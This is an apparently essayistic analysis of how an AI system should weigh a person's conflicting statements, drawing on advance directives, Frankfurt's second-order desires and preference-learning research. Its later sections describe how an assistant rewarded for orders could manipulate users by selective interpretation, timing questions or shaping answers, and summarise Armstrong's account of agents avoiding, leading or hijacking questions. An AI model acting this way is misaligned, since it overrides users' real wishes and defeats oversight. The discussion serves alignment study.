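*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons for and against such directives in 50 academic articles. The most common reason in favour, found in 38 articles, is that directives promote the patient's autonomy. The most common reason against, found in 26, is that they diminish it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that both may be right. A forced admission reduces autonomy if that means being able to do what one wants at the time, but can protect it if it means living by one's long-term plans or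 highest-order desires.

Some critics in the review appeal to John Stuart Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void because the signer gives up the liberty that makes contracts worth honouring. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the objection seems to apply only when a directive overrides a patient who still has capacity. They recommend *capacity-sensitive* directives, which override a refusal only if the patient lacked capacity when making it.

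### When the earlier self does not return

After a manic episode, a patient can usually look back and say whether the directive served her well, but a person with advanced dementia never can. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier self keeps its authority even then. His main example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asks what her doctors should do if she then develops such an illness.

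Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the enjoyment of music, from *critical interests*, which concern whether one's life as a whole has been good by one's own standards. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her contentment can't count as a change of mind about how that life should end. Her last competent decision still stands, an idea Dworkin calls *precedent autonomy*. He concedes that people might have other good reasons to treat her, but thinks doing so would violate her autonomy.

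The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia: Elegant Theory, Questionable Policy* (1995) that people who write such documents often know little about life with dementia and can't revise their instructions once they find out. She added that many people care less than Dworkin supposed about the shape of their lives and take each day as it comes. She also questioned whether the woman who signed the document and the woman in the care home are the same person, since they may share little memory or character. Either way, she argued, Margo would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

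Parfit's argument about lost desires supports Dresser, because Margo is more like the man who no longer wants to write poems than like Alice, who still wants to be healthy. Dworkin can answer that Parfit's man outgrew his wish, whereas Margo lost the ability to have one. But that answer doesn't address Dresser's point about ignorance. Unlike P, who describes episodes he has lived through, Margo was guessing about a condition she had never been in, and she may well have expected to be miserable.

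### When an earlier statement has its best claim

These cases suggest that a person's earlier statement has the strongest claim to govern when she had capacity at the time, foresaw the later request, said it should be refused, gave a reason, and set terms for being released. Strotz's warning about used cars adds the condition that she should not have made the statement to get something she wanted right then.

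Foresight matters because a request that someone predicted is weak evidence of a true change of mind. Suppose hunger alone would make Alice ask for fast food on four evenings out of five, and a true change of mind would make her ask every evening. Her request then multiplies the odds of a true change by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If hunger alone would make her ask on only one evening in fifty, the same request would multiply the odds by 50.

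Alice also has to name the request she wants refused, because a plan to eat well is not an instruction to refuse anything. Giving a reason lets the listener recognise when the commitment no longer applies. If Alice's doctor tells her that the worrying test results belonged to someone else, her reason for avoiding burgers is gone. Terms of release protect her against changes that neither she nor the assistant thought of. A Dutch directive has a maximum duration and conditions for stopping, and its writer can withdraw it while she is well. The earlier statement has no better standing than the later one unless the person had capacity when making it.

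Alice's first message does well on most counts. She foresaw that she would ask for unhealthy food, told the assistant to refuse, and linked the refusal to her health. Nothing suggests that she lacked capacity. But she didn't say what would release her from the commitment, and she still has capacity at ten at night, so a capacity-sensitive directive would not take effect. Her commitment is easier to defend than a psychiatric one because she can get around a refusal by making a phone call.

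Alice's case supports having the assistant decline to place the order and remind her why she asked it to refuse. It should give way if she reports a change that bears on her reason, or if she withdraws the commitment at breakfast. She could invent a new test result when she is hungry, but that seems a smaller risk than leaving her no way out when she is telling the truth. Directives can work similarly. Scholten and colleagues report that relatives and professionals can use them to remind a patient of her considered wishes and persuade her to accept admission voluntarily.

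The fifteen-year-old who told a music service to play only heavy metal has a much weaker claim over her forty-year-old self, who asks for string quartets. At fifteen, she did not foresee that request or ask anyone to refuse it. Even if she had written that she might go soft one day and that the service must then ignore her, her only reason would have been contempt for a taste she had not yet acquired, and the instruction would have had no end date. A service that still obeyed it twenty-five years later would be enforcing a preference that nobody held.

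### A learner that looks past a lapse

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to build a related view into a learning algorithm. The algorithm's data include a person's actions but no request to be held to a commitment. It therefore has to infer from someone's route to lunch whether a lapse reveals what she prefers.

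A diner walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives her one amount of utility when she arrives and another a step later. She weights utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), so a larger k means she favors the present more strongly. A naive diner plans as if she will weigh a later choice the way she does now, while a sophisticated diner knows that d will be zero when she gets there.

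As an example with invented numbers, let k = 1. A donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the café gives 6 on arrival and 6 one step later. The shortest route to the café takes five steps and passes a donut store after three.

| | Seen from the start | Seen from the donut store's door |
|---|---|---|
| Donut on the way | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 | 10 − 10/2 = 5 |
| Café | 6/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.86 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |

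The naive diner sets out for the café and ends up with a donut. The sophisticated diner predicts this and takes a seven-step detour that avoids the donut store on the way. The café is still worth 6/8 + 6/9 ≈ 1.42 to her by that route. If there were no detour, she would expect to give in on the way, so she might as well go straight to the other donut store, which is two steps from where she started and worth 10/3 − 10/4 ≈ 0.83.

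The learner runs this reasoning backwards. It considers many possible diners, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which shops are open, how strongly they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. Then it applies Bayes' rule:

P(diner | route) ∝ P(route | diner) × P(diner)

In words, a possible diner becomes more probable the better she predicts the observed route, in proportion to how probable she was beforehand.

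A lapse can therefore count as evidence that someone prefers the café. A diner who knew the area and just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer store. If she headed for the café but stopped at the farther store instead, she either acts largely at random or is naive. A naive diner must value the café more than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the store.

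Evans and colleagues then gave the learner data on three lunches by the same diner, two at the donut store and one at the café after a detour. The learner estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the café visit as a random error.

The paper compares these inferences with human judgements. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the lapse, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Without that background, explanations based on false beliefs or on a liking for one particular store did better than temptation, both in the model and among other participants. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% concluded that the diner preferred the café. Evans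 and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, though the usual formula for a 95% interval with 50 people gives about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It does suggest that people don't simply count meals, since the diner chose the donut store for two of the three lunches.

A critic can say that the learner finds a long-run preference because its designers put one there. In this model, a diner's preferences are what she would value if she did not discount, and the paper introduces discounting as a deviation from optimal choice. Another designer could describe the same diner as someone who enjoys donuts more when they are close, and count that enjoyment in full, in which case she made no mistake at the door. The choice between these descriptions is the same as the dispute between Alice's two messages, and later formal work confirms that behaviour alone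 often cannot settle such choices.

Evans and colleagues' best reply is that they do not assume that anyone is tempted. Their learner's hypotheses include diners who do not discount, and it would give those hypotheses more weight if they predicted the routes better. They also check the model's conclusions against the judgements of people with no stake in the theory, though they acknowledge that other standards are needed. The detour is the most persuasive part of this reply, because a diner who walks further to avoid a shop has acted against her own later craving without any theorist telling her that the craving was a bias.

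That answers the critic for the sophisticated diner, unless she was heading for a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. It is a much weaker answer for the naive diner, whose route can show that she discounts but not that discounting is a mistake. The people who judged her preferences were strangers who disagreed with one another. Evans and colleagues open the paper with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If he never throws a packet away or detours to avoid the tobacconist, a learner that observes only his behaviour has no evidence of that wish. He would have to state it, and the learner would then need a reason to rank it above his desire to smoke.

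## The case for what a person wants to want

Suppose the daily smoker tells an assistant that he wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. The assistant can't choose between these desires by obeying his latest statement, because he holds both at once, and he has made no earlier commitment that it could enforce. Frankfurt's theory offers a reason to side with his wish not to want the cigarette. That wish is about the craving, and the smoker took a side in his own conflict by forming it.

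### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, wanted to explain what separates persons from other creatures that have desires. Animals want things, and some seem to deliberate about how to get them, but he thought only humans appear to want different desires from the ones they have.

Some desires about desires have no bearing on what a person should be given. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and giving it to him might satisfy nothing that he wants. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Someone who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work does have a second-order volition, and he must already want to concentrate. People who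 ask an assistant for help resisting temptation are usually in his position.

Frankfurt compares the unwilling addict and the wanton with a third, willing addict. All three have the same physical dependence and end up taking the drug, but the willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. A learner that recorded only what the three men took would infer the same reward function for all of them. If it followed their second-order volitions instead, it would help the unwilling addict to abstain and leave the willing addict alone. The wanton has no second-order volitions for it to follow, since he doesn't care which of his desires prevails.

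Frankfurt writes that the unwilling addict, by wanting one of his conflicting desires to prevail, "makes one of them more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore disown the craving that moved him, while the willing addict can't. The willing addict's will isn't free, because his craving would have prevailed whatever he thought of it. But he still takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to be his will.

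In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) drew the stronger conclusion that a desire gives a person only the problem of whether to accept or reject it. He was disagreeing with philosophers who hold that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to get it. He imagined feeling a sudden, horrifying urge to kill his beloved son. He thought it would be preposterous to claim that the urge gave him a weak reason to shoot his son, outweighed by stronger reasons not to. If the smoker has rejected his craving in the same way, an assistant shouldn't weigh it against his health at all.

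Frankfurt also thinks people accept most of their desires without noticing, so an assistant needn't ask whether a user who wants coffee approves of wanting it.

The theory has an awkward consequence for systems that influence people. According to Frankfurt, an attitude is a person's own if she now accepts it as hers, however she came to have it. As early as 1971, he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and held that the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible when the addict took the drug. By the same test, Alice's taste for fast food would be truly her own once her assistant had soothed her into being content with it.

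### One more desire

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked why a person must care about her second-order desires. They are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, meaning that she has no preference about which of them prevails.

Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. She also thinks she has become a scold, and wishes she would stop disapproving of her own pleasures. If higher-order desires outrank lower ones, her second-order desire counts against smoking, but her third-order desire overrides it. A fourth-order desire could reverse the result again, so the answer depends on the order at which she stops.

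Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and argued in 1971 that a person can end it without stopping arbitrarily. When someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because she has decided that no further question remains. Watson objected that such a commitment is arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. If instead the commitment gives a desire its authority, the higher orders are unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires should move them. A smoker who judges that quitting is best will also want her desire to quit to prevail, but that desire gets its authority from her judgement.

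Watson therefore separates valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing it. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He admits that most people haven't fully worked these out. He also notes that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last. Alice may sincerely think at ten at night that the burger is worth having, though she would deny it at six and again at breakfast. Watson's account would support her first message even if she had never said anything about her own desires.

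Frankfurt later described identification as a decision. In *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988) he compared it to checking a sum. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person who stops checking need not believe that she will never find an error. She decides that further checking isn't warranted, while accepting that she may have reason to revise her answer later. Stopping can therefore be reasonable even when she could go on. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone stops checking. It is less clear what the smoker is checking, unless it is her judgement that quitting is worthwhile, which is what Watson thought mattered.

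Frankfurt also came to emphasise *wholeheartedness*, which means being fully clear about which side of a conflict one is on. A wholehearted person can still feel a craving she has rejected. Scanlon (2002) observes in *Reasons and Passions* that Frankfurt's concern shifted over twenty-five years from the question of when a person is responsible for acting on a desire to an ideal of psychic health. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later ideas stop the regress but doubts that they can define a person. Satisfaction, for Frankfurt, means roughly having no urge to change one's state of mind. Peeters finds this too weak a requirement, and identification too strong.

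These replies give the theory a clear answer for people who have made up their minds. A smoker who wholeheartedly wants to quit has rejected his craving, and an assistant can help him resist it. But Frankfurt accepted in 1971 that someone whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition. Neither desire is then more truly her own, and she is the sort of person who sends an assistant contradictory instructions.

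### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to challenge the idea that a person's considered principles represent her better than the desires that go against them. Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two armed men ask him who is on the raft, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has behaved badly because he was too weak to do right.

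On a simple reading of Frankfurt, Huck resembles the unwilling addict. He wants his sense of duty to move him, but his sympathy for Jim proves stronger. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for not handing Jim over, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being even though he can't put this into words. An assistant that ranked Huck's second-order desire above his sympathy would have helped him hand Jim over.

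Frankfurt can reply that he never claimed second-order volitions were good. He wrote that they need not express any moral view, and that people can form them capriciously. Huck's wish to do his duty would then be both his own and wrong. This reply protects the theory as an account of which desires are a person's own, but it weakens the case for having an assistant act on the theory.

Arpaly's challenge also extends to which of Huck's attitudes count as his own. Scanlon supports her with the example of a husband who is certain that his wife's feelings matter, but who never thinks of them when he makes plans, so he carefully reminds himself to consider them. She may appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he has to make it. Scanlon concludes that a person's spontaneous reactions, even those he disapproves of, belong to him along with his reflective judgements. By this reasoning,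 Huck's sympathy is as much a part of him as his sense of duty.

A defender of Frankfurt could say that Huck was never wholehearted. After lying to the men, he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. But an assistant on the raft would have had to act before then, when it had heard only his firm resolve to turn Jim in.

The same difficulty can arise without a moral emergency. Watson describes a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. On Frankfurt's later view, an assistant should give those inclinations no weight. Many people would think the man's shame needed examining before anyone helped him act on it.

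### Wanting to quit and thinking one should

Huck may not have had a second-order desire. He believed that he *ought* to want to turn Jim in, and a person can believe that without wanting to want it. Likewise, a smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may mean it, or she may be saying what her doctor expects to hear.

Watson noticed that attitudes from a person's upbringing are easy to mistake for her values. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, or recoil from divorce and even say that "divorce is wicked", though she sees no reason to stay married. These attitudes come with moral language and guilt, but they can persist when she judges against them. A learner that treats every "I shouldn't want this" as a second-order desire will often act on attitudes from her upbringing that she doesn't endorse.

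According to Watson, valuing something involves being disposed to pursue it, so a person doesn't value something if it never moves her in suitable circumstances. This suggests a test, which is to offer the smoker a free, painless pill that would end her craving for good. If she takes it at once, her wish was probably real. If she hesitates, she may only have thought that she ought to want to quit, or she may be craving a cigarette at that moment. The test is therefore better at confirming a second-order desire than at ruling one out.

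An assistant could avoid the question by asking instead whether smoking is bad for her. The medical facts are clear and affect how seriously to take her wish, but whether they settle the question depends on how much she values a long life compared with the pleasure of smoking. An assistant that decided this for her would no longer be following any of her statements.

### Correcting behaviour with meta-preferences

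Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* brings a similar idea into AI alignment. Armstrong begins with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine tries to help a person maximise a reward function that only she knows. But people often don't know their own reward function. They put off tasks they would prefer to get on with, and they hold prejudices they would rather not have. When a person's words and behaviour conflict, Armstrong sees nothing in the method that favours either. The machine could conclude that either her behaviour or her words reveal her true preferences, depending on how its designers model human rationality.

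He proposes that the machine should explicitly model people's meta-preferences and aim to follow them. It would start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and correct them for bias. An *unendorsed factor* is something that influences her decisions against her wishes, such as prejudice or worry. A *decision desideratum* is a property she wants her decision-making to have but that it lacks, such as consistency over short periods. The two categories overlap. Someone who wants to stop reversing her plans is asking for consistency, but she could equally call the approaching deadline an unendorsed factor.

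On this model, something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Suppose a manager scores identical job applications 7 out of 10 under one name and 5 under another. If he doesn't want names to influence him, the learner should remove the two-point gap. If he has no objection at any level, the learner keeps the gap as part of what he prefers. Designers therefore don't have to decide in advance what counts as a bias, as they did in the donut-shop study. But a prejudice also remains in the model if the person is content with it.

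Armstrong isn't sure how to weigh preferences of different orders, so he provisionally lets higher ones override all lower ones. He allows three levels above ordinary preferences and notes that adding levels indefinitely might not lead to a stable answer. He shows why one level of correction may not be enough, but Watson's objection still applies because he doesn't explain why a higher-order preference should have authority over a lower one.

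In a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back to say that there is also cherry, and he says that in that case he will have the blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like this, and might endorse a rule that an option they don't take should not affect their choice between the others. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one, but if the large slice is gone, she takes the small one. She would probably defend her manners against the rule, which requires a preference at a still higher level, one that supports what she was already doing.

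Armstrong also stresses that many meta-preferences are conditional. A person may want to adopt a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. More strangely, she may want to keep a belief even against strong evidence but drop it if most of her friends do. A learner that records only the unconditional part of these preferences will get them all wrong. Alice's wish not to want burgers, for instance, may depend on her test results.

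We also don't know how many meta-preferences people have. In a discussion of Armstrong's posts, one participant suggested that a learner could settle inconsistencies by appealing to higher and higher orders of preference, but another doubted that most people have articulated preferences beyond about two levels. The second participant thought that when people notice a tension between their values and can't ignore it, they often go by feeling and by what those around them think, and seldom by a principle. The first said that this didn't match their own experience. Both may be right about themselves, since people who enjoy debating meta-preferences online probably have more of them than most. With anyone else, a learner that looks for a third-order preference may find none, or may prompt the person to invent one.

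### What clicks leave out

Social media companies face a simpler version of this problem on a very large scale. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that their recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees next, frustrate people's second-order desires by design. A system of this kind predicts how a user will respond to each item and ranks the items accordingly. Brown quotes a simplified formula:

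Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for the probability of what follows in brackets. The positive terms predict what the user will do, while the negative ones penalise certain kinds of content. No term represents whether she wants to be someone who watches such things. The penalty for clickbait comes closest, but it applies equally to a user who hates clickbait and to one who enjoys it without regret.

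Brown gives the example of someone who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds on another. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it, or it may just have been eye-catching. He may think watching such videos is a waste of time and prefer something quite different. He may have watched because he hated it, or he may not have watched at all because his spouse was talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observing people's choices can't reveal their underlying preferences without other sources of information, such as introspection and discussion.

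The argument is convincing for clicks and viewing time. It is weaker for behaviour in general, because some actions do reveal a second-order desire, such as the diner taking a detour around the donut store, or someone limiting her own screen time or deleting an app every Sunday night. But most people give no such evidence, and a company that measures success by engagement has little reason to look for it.

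Brown proposes that platforms should ask users what they want from their recommendations. Platforms could run surveys, offer a choice between ranking systems, or build a recommender that users can talk to. He acknowledges that many people don't use the controls they already have, but thinks this may not be true of more ambitious ones. Researchers must also choose the right questions, and the companies must let the answers change the ranking.

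He also wants recommenders to explain themselves, because people draw conclusions about who they are from what they see. In one of his examples, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives to counteract this, but the system was relying mainly on her neighbourhood. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed these posts would not have helped, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. An explanation that made this clear could prevent her from forming a second-order desire based on a mistake. According to Brown, however, engineers still cannot explain the most sophisticated recommenders.

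### What asking can settle

Asking works well for the man who stopped for twelve seconds. One question could establish that his spouse was talking to him, and another that he thinks he watches too many such videos. He hadn't stated a preference, so there was nothing to overrule. Brown's remedy is strongest where a person has a settled view that she never had a chance to express to the system.

Asking helps less with the smoker, who has already described both desires. If the assistant asks which one he wants to prevail and he says the wish to quit, Frankfurt would consider that answer decisive. But Watson would ask why this latest desire has more authority than the others, and Huck would have given an equally clear answer on the raft.

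A person's second-order desires can also change over the day, just as her appetite does. At ten at night Alice may say she wishes she were more relaxed about food, and at breakfast that she wishes she had more self-control. Both statements are about what she wants to want, but they support opposite food orders. It may be sensible to prefer the breakfast statement because she was calmer then, but that is a rule about when to believe her, and it would work equally well for first-order desires, such as whether she wants a burger.

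Brown cites research by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggesting that people construct some preferences only when someone asks for them. He imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and who then comes to endorse a desire to paint. If the colleague had asked which of her cases she was proudest of, she might have gone back to her desk content. *Learning (meta-)preferences* raises the same concern about AI, which can influence which meta-preference someone endorses by choosing what to ask. Armstrong suggests learning from behaviour that the AI couldn't have influenced, such as what the person did last year. But he recognizes that the problem returns if the AI has to work out what the person would have said last year if someone had asked.

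An answer that a question helped to produce can still be worth following. On Frankfurt's later view, identifying with a desire is a decision, and people often make decisions because someone asks them to. The lawyer may paint for thirty years and never doubt that she chose well. But her first answer doesn't show whether she has decided or only had a thought. An assistant can learn more by asking again a week later in different words, and by asking what she thinks is worth doing and why, as Watson's account would suggest. If she gives the same answer in the morning and at night, and can say what would change her mind, the assistant has good grounds to treat it as her considered view. If her answers shift with the wording, she probably hasn't decided, and an assistant that keeps asking may end up making the decision for her.

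## How a learner can pick the statement that suits it

An assistant that keeps asking Alice what she really wants may end up deciding for her, either by accident or because its training rewards one answer more than another. Her latest statement, her earlier commitment and her wishes about what to want all have serious defenders, so the assistant can give a respectable argument for following any of them.

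Suppose a food delivery company builds Alice's assistant and rewards it in training for every order it places. The assistant then scores better by following her request for fast food than by following her request that it refuse. Even without desires of its own, an assistant can pick the statement that suits it if its objective favours some answers and it has enough freedom in settling conflicts to reach them.

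The assistant could arrive at the burger by interpreting, timing or shaping. *Interpreting* means treating one real statement as what Alice wants and dismissing the others as errors, for instance by classing her first message as a passing worry. *Timing* means asking her when she is likely to give the convenient answer, such as at ten at night and never at breakfast. *Shaping* means changing what she will say, for instance by soothing her worries until she stops caring about her health. None of these requires the assistant to misreport anything, so an auditor who compared its records with Alice's messages would find no discrepancies.

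### Explaining the other statements away

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that no amount of evidence about a person's behaviour can, on its own, show which of her statements expresses a real preference and which is a mistake. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a *planner*, which describes how she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same ones.

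If Alice orders a burger every Friday, several explanations fit her orders equally well. She may plan perfectly and get exactly what she wants, or she may be giving in to temptation. She may also always pick the worst option by her own standards, or have no preferences and order mechanically. The last two explanations are absurd, but her orders alone can't rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here, because the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Explaining Alice's behavior by temptation requires describing both what she wants and how she goes wrong, while explaining it as perfect planning only requires describing what she does and treating that as what she wants. A learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get them from observation. Carroll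 and colleagues cite this proof among their reasons for doubting that anyone can recover a person's "true reward function".

People often make assumptions about which choices were mistakes. If a friend orders a burger and groans about it the next day, most of us take the groan as regret. That is usually sound, but a learner that is allowed to choose its own assumptions about mistakes can also choose what it concludes the person wants.

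Skalse and Abate show that a serious ambiguity remains even if designers rule out the absurd planners. They assume that the learner knows exactly how a person discounts the future and whether she foresees her own reversals. In their model, she chooses an option more often the more valuable it looks to her, so a learner with unlimited observations can infer how much better one option looks to her than another. But it still can't learn enough about her rewards to work out what she should do under a different way of discounting.

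The woman in their gym example values a reward at half its full worth when it is one step away and at a third when it is two steps away. She is naive, so at the front desk she believes that she will exercise. A second woman, whose numbers are invented here, discounts in the same way but enjoys owning a membership and gets nothing from exercise.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes owning a membership |
|---|---|---|
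| Reward for buying | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward afterwards | +30 | 0 |
| At the desk, best plan that includes buying | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | +1 |
| In the gym, value of exercising | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Buying and exercising, without discounting | +13 | 0 |
| Buying and going home, without discounting | −1 | +1 |

Both women value going home at 0 wherever they are. At the desk, both value buying a membership at 1, and in the gym, both value exercising at -1. They will therefore buy memberships and skip workouts equally often, so a learner can't tell them apart however long it watches them in this gym. But a learner that takes the long-run view, without discounting, should urge the first woman to exercise and leave the second alone.

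Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers nearly every setting in which the decisions end after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under one way of discounting but calls for a different *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) under the other. The theorem requires only that the two ways of discounting give the next step different weights relative to the present one.

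The result concerns only behaviour, so asking the women would probably settle the matter unless their answers conflict. The first woman, for example, may sincerely say at the desk that she wants to get fit and in the gym that she wants to go home. The learner must then decide which statement to believe.

### What free choice is worth

An invented illustration gives a sense of how much a learner could gain just by choosing which statement governs. Suppose a person has made n conflicting statements. Following any of them brings the learner a payoff between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each payoff independent of the others. If a fixed rule selects the statement without regard to the payoffs, the learner earns 1/2 on average, whatever the rule is. If the learner can look at the payoffs and follow the most profitable statement, it earns on average

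n/(n + 1)

The highest of the n payoffs is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The highest payoff therefore has an average of n/(n + 1).

Alice might say both what she wants and what she wants to want before dinner, again at dinner and again the next morning. That gives the learner six candidate statements, and choosing freely among them gets it 6/7, or about 0.86. Two candidates already give 0.67, so much of the gain comes from having any choice at all.

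If what is good for Alice is unrelated to the learner's payoff, the statement it chooses is no better for her, on average, than one picked at random. If her interests directly oppose the learner's, so that her benefit is 1 minus its payoff, her average benefit is 1/7, or about 0.14. She benefits from the learner's freedom to choose a statement only to the extent that its objective already matches what is good for her.

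Real payoffs would not be independent. If Alice wants a burger at dinner and also wishes she were more relaxed about food, both statements favour the delivery company, so the second gives it little more to choose from. The company gains most from being free to choose among statements when people are in conflict with themselves, and it would gain nothing if all six statements supported the same order.

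A fixed rule keeps an assistant from gaining this way by interpreting statements, but the assistant can still choose when to ask for them. If it must always obey Alice's latest statement, it can ask for a new one when she is likely to give the answer that suits it.

### Asking when the answer will be convenient

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent that learns values from people while already acting on its current ones. If the agent understands the people it asks, it can predict their answers. It may then avoid a question, or ask it in a way that should produce a different answer. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*, meaning that the agent's current values partly determine its future ones through its effects on its surroundings.

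Such an agent could choose whom to ask, or ask when people are particularly tired or particularly alert. It could use ambiguous words or leading questions. It could also exploit differences like the one in the trolley problem, where people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of it. The two cases are formally similar, so an agent that generalises from examples could present whichever one leads to the answer that suits it. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions, whereas someone asked when tired still answers sincerely.

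Armstrong works through the problem with a thought experiment called Cake or Death, based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is split evenly on whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is right, and it will fully accept the answer. Until then, it scores each outcome by both standards and gives each a weight of one half.

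Suppose the agent can either bake one cake or kill three people, and has worked out that the answer to its question would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, so killing three people will score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If its options were three cakes or one death instead, it would score 3 by asking and 1.5 by not asking, so it would give up almost 1.5 units to get the question asked.

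The agent can know what it would hear and still remain undecided, which is strange. A person who was sure that a trusted adviser would condemn a plan would normally already count that against the plan. This agent's values change only when someone actually makes the statement, and Armstrong compares the result to plausible deniability.

The agent can also have a reason to avoid a statement without knowing which side it will favour. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will learn before acting whether cakes or deaths are easier. If each is equally likely to be the right option, the agent can make three of the easier one and expect to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder option is right. After hearing this, the agent will make one of the harder option and score 1. It therefore does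 better by avoiding the source, although the message is as likely to support cakes as deaths.

A small design error can produce the same reluctance in an agent that has no idea what it will hear. Asking should be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because the agent will learn what is right to make, make it and value it fully. But if the designers' formula judges those later actions by the agent's present, divided values, each outcome counts for only half as much. Asking is then worth 1, so the agent stays silent to get 1.5. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

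If Alice's assistant earns three points for a delivered burger and one for helping her cook, it is in a similar position to the agent. It can expect a higher score if it asks what she wants at ten at night than if it asks at breakfast, when she is likely to choose cooking. These calculations assume idealised agents that always maximise their expected score. A real assistant may be unable to predict Alice's choices as well, though it would not be hard to predict that she will want a burger at ten at night.

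### Two philosophers

A learner that picks its timing chooses when to ask for an answer the person already has. *Humans are not agents*, a post by Armstrong, describes someone who has no answer until the learner helps to bring one about. In its example, a man does not want to live beyond a hundred, but he wants to live until next year and will predictably want the same every year he is alive. His short-term wish, repeated every year, amounts to a wish to live forever.

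A man's long-term and short-term preferences conflict, and he can't yet say which should prevail because he hasn't formed a view. Someone else keeps his diary and must arrange for him to meet one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise him to follow his long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz will advise him to follow his short-term ones. He will argue for a while with whichever philosopher he meets, then accept the advice and keep to it whoever he meets afterwards.

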